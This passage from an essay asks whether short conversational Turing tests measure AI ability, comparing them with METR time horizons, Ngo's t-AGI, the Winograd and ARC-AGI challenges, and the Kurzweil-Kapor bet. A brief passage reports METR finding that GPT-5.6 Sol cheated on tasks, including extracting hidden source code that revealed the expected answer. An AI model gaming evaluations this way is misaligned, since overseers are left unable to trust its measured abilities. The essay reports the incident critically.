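| GPT-4o | Called human 77% of the time, two-party | About 5 minutes (3 to 10) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Won 56% of games, three-party | – |
| GPT-5 | Won 59% of games, three-party | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |

The two-party and three-party percentages aren't comparable, so the table can't show how closely chat scores follow horizons. In the same kind of chat, GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than GPT-4, but its estimated horizon was less than two minutes longer, and the two horizon ranges overlap between 3 and 6.9 minutes.

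In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons in the January update by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Taking the full 20 per cent off GPT-5's horizon would leave 171 minutes, still almost fifty times GPT-4's January figure.

A chat can't reveal a gap like this because once judges can no longer find anything inhuman about a machine, further abilities, such as debugging a large program, don't raise its score. A low score doesn't reliably show inability either, since GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA.

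### Present systems can do much longer tasks

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its 3.5 minutes is a poor guide to what models can do now. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The suite had too few long tasks to measure such models well. None took more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or longer. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

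The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply. These estimates are good enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but not to rank two models that both work at the limit of the task suite.

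*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but they continue a trend METR had already measured.

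Long tasks can be gamed, as short chats can. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it scored such attempts.

### Work without an answer key

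A model's time horizon is a better guide than small talk to whether it can do several hours of programming, but a much poorer guide to other work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and can be marked automatically. METR found that models did substantially worse when people assessed the work as a whole. It also compares the models with a new hire or freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

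The November update tested this more directly by including work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A chat with expert judges would need to predict results more like these, because experts care about good judgment as well as correct answers.

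Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed tasks without help in the company's own research.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents complete slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 per cent horizon at OpenAI is probably around two or three hours, far short of a working week. The kind of task also made a large difference. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model's training but only 35 per cent at launching it.

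In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the chart doesn't measure ordinary research work. But success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so there is progress, even if he is right about its level and pace.

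If carefully timed programming tasks predict real research this imperfectly, it would be surprising if ten minutes of conversation did better.

### General intelligence for ten minutes

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposed defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how long human experts get for each task, instead of using the usual single threshold. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when the experts, but not the system, are limited to a fixed time *t* per task.

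| Human time limit | Examples of what the system must do better than experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects, answer trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Justify an opinion, answer questions about a short text |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1 day | Review scientific papers, negotiate business deals |
| 1 month | Supervise large projects, make new scientific discoveries |
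| 1 year | Almost everything |

A ten-minute AGI would fall between the second and third rows. It would spot a problem in a clause better than most lawyers, but it might not match a lawyer who had an hour to write an opinion on the whole contract.

Passing a ten-minute chat doesn't make a machine a ten-minute AGI, which by Ngo's definition has to beat experts at most kinds of thinking. The machine in a Turing test only has to seem as human as the other witness. The chat also consists of twenty very short tasks rather than one ten-minute task, because at two questions a minute the witness spends at most about half a minute on each answer. METR similarly counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because none of the problems depends on the others.

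A conversation can be more connected than that if the judge keeps building on earlier answers. But to test for a ten-minute AGI, she would have to compare the AI's results with those of experts on tasks that take a person the full ten minutes, and one chat would have room for only one such task.

Ngo expected time to matter because staying coherent for long is hard even for people, and because a language model's situation becomes less like those in its training as a task goes on. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. He guessed this time limit would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double about every five and a half months. METR's time horizons have grown faster than that since 2024, but they mostly cover software, whereas Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks.

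### What a skilled judge could sample

Defenders of a short test can argue that a good judge can assess ability at longer work without watching a machine for a week. Jones and Bergen note that a judge can "drill down on perceived weaknesses", and some short answers are possible only after long preparation. A commenter on Ngo's post gives the example of physicist Edward Witten, who could answer many questions about string theory in a second by drawing on intuitions he had built up over years. The commenter had also spent a month or two helping to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and could then immediately list the consequences if a colleague suggested a weaker laser.

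Ngo replied that it would be unfair to test a machine on the questions one expert had been studying. The commenter suggested asking Witten to pose and then answer a question that no AI could. This would be a good way for an expert judge to start, though it would test the machine's knowledge of physics more than its ability to do a month's research.

If a person shows in a short chat that she understands a new lidar well, we can expect her to manage something similar next time, because she must have worked it out or learnt it from someone who did. A language model may instead have absorbed the answer in training from the writing of people who did the work. To find out whether the model can work things out for itself, the judge would need to give it something unfamiliar, such as an invented machine with strange rules, and see how well it learned. The judge could do a little of this in ten minutes,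 but couldn't reproduce a month of taking a machine apart.

Long work also requires a level of reliability that a short chat can barely measure. Suppose a forty-hour job has 480 five-minute steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A machine that gets 99 per cent of steps right would finish fewer than one job in a hundred, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right would finish 62 per cent. If the judge asks twenty questions as hard as those steps, the first machine has an 82 per cent chance of answering them all correctly and the second has a 98 per cent chance. Most chats would therefore show no difference between a machine that almost always fails at the job and one that usually succeeds.

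A large trial could tell the two machines apart if the judges noticed their mistakes, because over 200 chats the first would make about forty and the second about four. But real machines can find and correct their own errors during a long job, so one that does this well could succeed despite making many mistakes. Isolated questions give it little chance to show this ability.

A ten-minute conversation might be more useful after a long task than in place of one. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which doctoral candidates take after years of work on a thesis. A tester could give the machine a week's work and then let an expert ask why it chose one method over another, what it tried that failed, and what would change if one of its assumptions were wrong. A machine that had extracted the answer from hidden code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, might struggle to explain how it reached that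 answer. The expert would first need to read the work, which would take much longer than ten minutes.

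## When is it fair to change the standard after a machine has met it?

It is fair to drop a test if a machine passed it without the ability the test was supposed to measure, but not just because people dislike the result. People often disagree about which of these reasons is behind a change, and arguments about short conversational tests tend to end with each side accusing the other of changing the standard unfairly.

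### Two complaints

Enthusiasts complain that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes a 1991 interview in which Kurzweil said that once researchers master an area of AI, "it ceases to be considered AI", just as a trick stops being magic when you know how it's done. His example was machine vision, already a $300 million business that hardly anyone thought of as AI. The habit he described is real, though he had an interest in claiming the credit because he had founded companies in pattern and speech recognition.

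Sometimes, though, people have good reason to change their minds. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that programs mastered draughts, chess and Go with little effect on AI in general. They add that most people are bad at these games and no less intelligent for it. When a machine plays superb chess and can do nothing else, we learn that chess requires less general intelligence than we thought. The AI effect is unfair when someone dismisses an achievement without saying what was missing.

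Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that enthusiasts lower the standard until a machine can meet it. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people they were human. The headline is defensible, since Turing's own forecast concerned about five minutes of questions. But Kurzweil uses the same name for a much longer test, and he says a computer that passes it has demonstrated human-level intelligence. A reader with that test in mind will conclude far too much from the headline. Jones and Bergen called their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, but the 2026 title specifies "a standard three-party Turing test", which is harder to misread.

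Both the easy and the hard versions of the test are older than the machines people now argue about. The five-minute limit dates from 1950, and Dennett was already insisting on unrestricted questions in 1985. Metaculus opened its question about a two-hour test with expert judges in July 2022, more than two years before GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute one. People who always wanted a longer test aren't changing their standard by asking for one now, but anyone who accepted five minutes until a machine passed has to explain what changed.

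### Three changes that look alike

People use "moving the goalposts" for at least three different things. A critic may retire a test because a machine passed it without having the ability it was meant to measure, which is reasonable if the critic can show this. A critic may also reject a test only because they didn't want a machine to pass. And an enthusiast may replace a hard test with an easier one but keep the name, so that a pass sounds more impressive than it is.

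Fair and unfair changes to the standard can be hard for an outsider to tell apart, because everyone claims to have a principled reason. Three checks help, and they apply to enthusiasts as well as sceptics.

| Check | For someone who rejects a pass | For someone who announces one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did anyone make this objection before the pass? | Did they name this test as the standard before the pass? |
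| Content | Does the objection name a missing ability that we can test? | Does the test measure the ability they now claim? |
| Commitment | Will they accept the result of the next test, whatever it is? | Will they withdraw the claim if the machine fails? |

The timing of an objection is the easiest sign of fairness to check but the least conclusive. An objection can be right or wrong whether it comes before or after the machine meets the standard. For example, a teacher who discovers after an exam that the questions had leaked can fairly set a new one. But a late objection needs better evidence than an early one, because the person making it already knows which result to explain away.

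An objection such as "it doesn't really understand" fails the content check unless the speaker can say what a machine that understood would do differently. An objection to how a machine works, like Block's, can still pass if researchers can find out how it works.

Commitment to a standard is the hardest thing to judge, because people can promise to accept a result and then change their minds. People can also commit to different tests. Marcus, for example, has long argued that conversation is the wrong test and has proposed another. A commenter on an online forum suggests checking whether people's mistakes favor one side, since an honest person should be too generous to machines about as often as too harsh. The commenter suspects that AI companies have a financial reason to be harsh, because they would lose money if the law treated their machines as people. But they also have a financial reason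 to be generous, because they profit from announcing that their machines are as clever as people.

Enthusiasts sometimes do poorly on these checks too. In a *Nature* comment arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, Chen and colleagues both set out three levels of evidence and declared the first two reached. The levels may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the results influenced how they were defined.

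It is fair to set a harder test, or a different kind of test, after a machine has passed one, as long as the earlier pass still counts. A pupil who moves on to a more difficult exam keeps her first certificate. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes a proposal published in *Science* in August to stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. The proposal appeared after machines had passed the old test, but Hayes and Ford had already objected to imitation in 1995. It would change the standard unfairly only if someone used it to deny that the machines had passed.

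### The Winograd schema challenge

The best-documented case of researchers giving up a test after a machine passed it involves a test they had proposed as an improvement on Turing's. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) suggested replacing conversation with questions about short sentences. One sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the question is what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program that always picks the first noun will be right about only one sentence in each pair.

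Levesque and colleagues wanted to stop machines from evading questions with jokes and changes of subject. They considered short conversations "usually inconclusive" and thought the Loebner Prize's five minutes were far too short. A person would need about 25 minutes to answer the fifty questions in their own test, and marking it would not require an expert judge. They claimed that a machine that answered correctly would very probably be doing something we would call thinking in a person.

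The challenge looked hard for several years. In 2016, the best of six programs got 58 per cent right in a preliminary round with similar questions. By November 2019, a system had scored 90.1 per cent on the standard set, close to the roughly 95 per cent that people score. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the original proposers, then wrote with Kocijan that the challenge had been beaten but that the problem of giving machines common sense remained.

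The objection to the test was raised long before a machine passed it. That makes this a less clear example of the AI effect than it looks, even though the people who had vouched for the test disowned its result. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later, the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to do it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

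Both sides could also find support in the 2012 paper that proposed the test. If statistical methods applied to large collections of text worked better than reasoning from stored knowledge, the proposers wrote, "so be it". But they also said that a system using statistics alone would not be following "the spirit of the test".

It matters more whether the machines really lacked the ability. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) retested a language model that had trained on about 40,000 similar sentences. The model got 89.7 per cent of single sentences right, but both sentences in only 79.4 per cent of pairs. The lower score is less damning than it looks, because a person who made mistakes at random on 10 per cent of the sentences would get both right only about 80 per cent of the time.

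Two other results are more persuasive. Elazar and colleagues cut sentences down to fragments such as "because it is too large", from which a reader can't tell what didn't fit into what. The model still chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, so it must have been using clues other than the situation the sentence describes. Without the special training, the language models they tested did no better than chance when they had to get both sentences right.

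A later study, *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. The researchers reworded sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger set of the same kind, and every model they tried did worse. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 per cent. They found that memorised sentences had little effect on the scores, so cheating is an unlikely explanation. But they also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, they measured the probability a model assigned to the words after the answer, and for the reworded ones, the probability of the answer itself. Some of the fall may come from that change rather than the new wording.

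Retiring the challenge was therefore fair, mostly because of what Elazar and colleagues found. But their evidence concerns models from 2018 and 2019 that were trained for this task, and Kocijan and colleagues accept that it doesn't cover later models that succeed without such training. Someone who says in 2026 that language models have no common sense needs to test current models, and so does an enthusiast who cites an old pass.

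The result of the commitment check is less clear here. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large collection of small, similar questions can test common sense. They would rather have a machine read a long document and answer open questions about it, carry out a new task from spoken instructions, or face a questioner who probes how deeply it understands. These are tests a machine could pass, but Kocijan and colleagues don't say what score would satisfy them. The last test also needs someone like Turing's examiner, whose verdicts the challenge was meant to replace. They recognise the difficulty, and say that if they had required machines to explain their answers, they would probably now be writing about how hard explanations are to mark.

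### Puzzles in the conversation

Another forum commenter argued that the language models of 2025 couldn't pass a rigorous Turing test because any competent panel of judges would include puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. People could solve them but the models couldn't. The commenter wondered whether this was unfairly changing the standard, but pointed out that Turing's own judge gives the witness a chess problem. The other person in the discussion agreed that the puzzles would expose the models, and thought they disagreed only about what to call a Turing test.

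By July 2026, a model had scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The commenter's argument had done well on the content check because it named an ability that anyone could measure and that machines didn't have at the time. That also meant the argument could stop working, as it now has.

That doesn't prove that a machine would now pass a rigorous Turing test. The commenter had offered the puzzles only as an easy example of something that would expose a model, and could look for another. But if a rigorous test always includes whatever machines can't yet do, they will fail it by definition as long as any such task remains. Their failure then shows only that people can still do something machines can't. A critic can avoid this by listing the tasks in advance and accepting the result on that list, even if the critic later proposes a harder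 one.

The puzzles also don't fit well into a short text chat. The largest grids have 900 squares, so a judge typing 200 characters a minute would need four and a half minutes to enter one grid. The puzzle also wouldn't help the judge unless the human witness could solve it. Reporting the puzzle score separately would be simpler and would make it clear what the machine had passed. The commenter similarly suggested saying that models pass a weak, restricted Turing test but not an unrestricted one with hostile judges.

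### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to those puzzles, consists of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the games came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

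A sceptic can quote the lower score and an enthusiast the higher one without saying anything false. The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare models, because the same software can run any company's model. The 99.9 per cent figure is more useful for judging what the best available system can do, provided the extra software manages the task without supplying answers. Both numbers are useful as long as people say which one they mean, but it is unfair to choose between them after seeing which suits your argument.

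The same choice arises in a Turing test, where GPT-4.5 did about twice as well with a persona prompt as without one. People wrote that prompt, just as people wrote the software around Astra. Anyone who counts the prompt as part of the machine has little reason to object when OpenAI counts its software. If someone dismisses the 99.9 per cent because the model had help, they should be equally suspicious of a low Turing test score from a model with bad instructions.

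OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that its score could hardly go any higher. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Whether a critic who agrees with the foundation is changing the standard unfairly depends on what that critic said in March. Someone who used the models' near-zero scores to argue that they had no general intelligence should at least count the new scores as evidence for it. They don't have to treat the scores as proof, because an ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being enough for it.

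### What rules written in advance can settle

If both sides agree on the rules before a test, they have less to argue about afterwards. Jones and Bergen, for example, registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder for anyone to pick out a flattering comparison once the results were in.

But registering a trial doesn't settle what a pass means. Rapaport describes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. Fixing the pass mark in advance could persuade some of the last group, if they had accepted the rules. But it can't resolve the dispute between the first two groups, who already agree on the result and disagree about intelligence.

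A bet goes further, since each side agrees to the terms and has something to lose. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a bet about AGI that Marcus offered Elon Musk, based on a list of five tasks. One was to convert arbitrary proofs in the mathematical literature from ordinary language into a form that software can check. Marcus closed a loophole in a programming task by ruling out solutions that glued together existing code. Other experts added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

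The offer is a good sign of commitment, because Marcus named abilities and risked money on them. But nobody had taken the bet, so nobody on the other side had agreed that failing these tasks would count against them. The terms would also need more detail before anyone could settle the bet. "Arbitrary" proofs could mean every proof ever published or just a random sample, and people would disagree about whether a machine that handled 95 per cent of them had passed.

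### The bet on 2029

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, which requires two-hour interviews, was still open in October 2026. No official session appears to have taken place, and neither man appears to have conceded. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Passes in the five- and fifteen-minute tests don't count toward the bet because those trials didn't follow its rules.

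Kurzweil can call a session before 2029 if he pays for it or raises the money, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can refuse to hold more than two before the final one. He refused to claim that Eugene Goostman had won him the bet, as Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported, and this counts in his favour under the commitment check.

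According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass by 2029 and thinks the date may even be conservative. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about this bet. In a copy from October 2025, the 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. At about the same time, the median forecast for when a machine would pass the long test with expert judges was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass by the end of that year. The forecasters may think expert judges make a test harder, but the two tests also have different pass marks and attracted different forecasters.

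The bet's rules protect both men from most attempts to change the standard later. The men can change a rule only by agreement, and only if it turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of identifying human-level intelligence. If either man is unavailable, the bet's committee decides. The clause about Turing's aim could still lead to a dispute, because people have disagreed about his aims for decades.

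Another of Kurzweil's rules, the ban on human witnesses who have enhanced their intelligence with machines, has become harder to apply. In 2002 it would have excluded hardly anyone, if the committee ignored ordinary computing. By 2029 it may be difficult to find educated adults who have never used a chatbot to study or write. The committee will have to decide whether such use counts as enhancement, and by then each side will know which answer would help it.

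A machine could also lose because it is obviously cleverer than a human. Traders on Manifold have discussed this possibility, and one recalls the argument that Kapor would be going against the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because a machine wasn't "dumb enough". Under the rules as written, Kapor would win, and his charity should get the money. But it would be odd to treat the loss as evidence that machines hadn't reached human-level intelligence, since the judges would have identified this one by noticing that it had exceeded that level.
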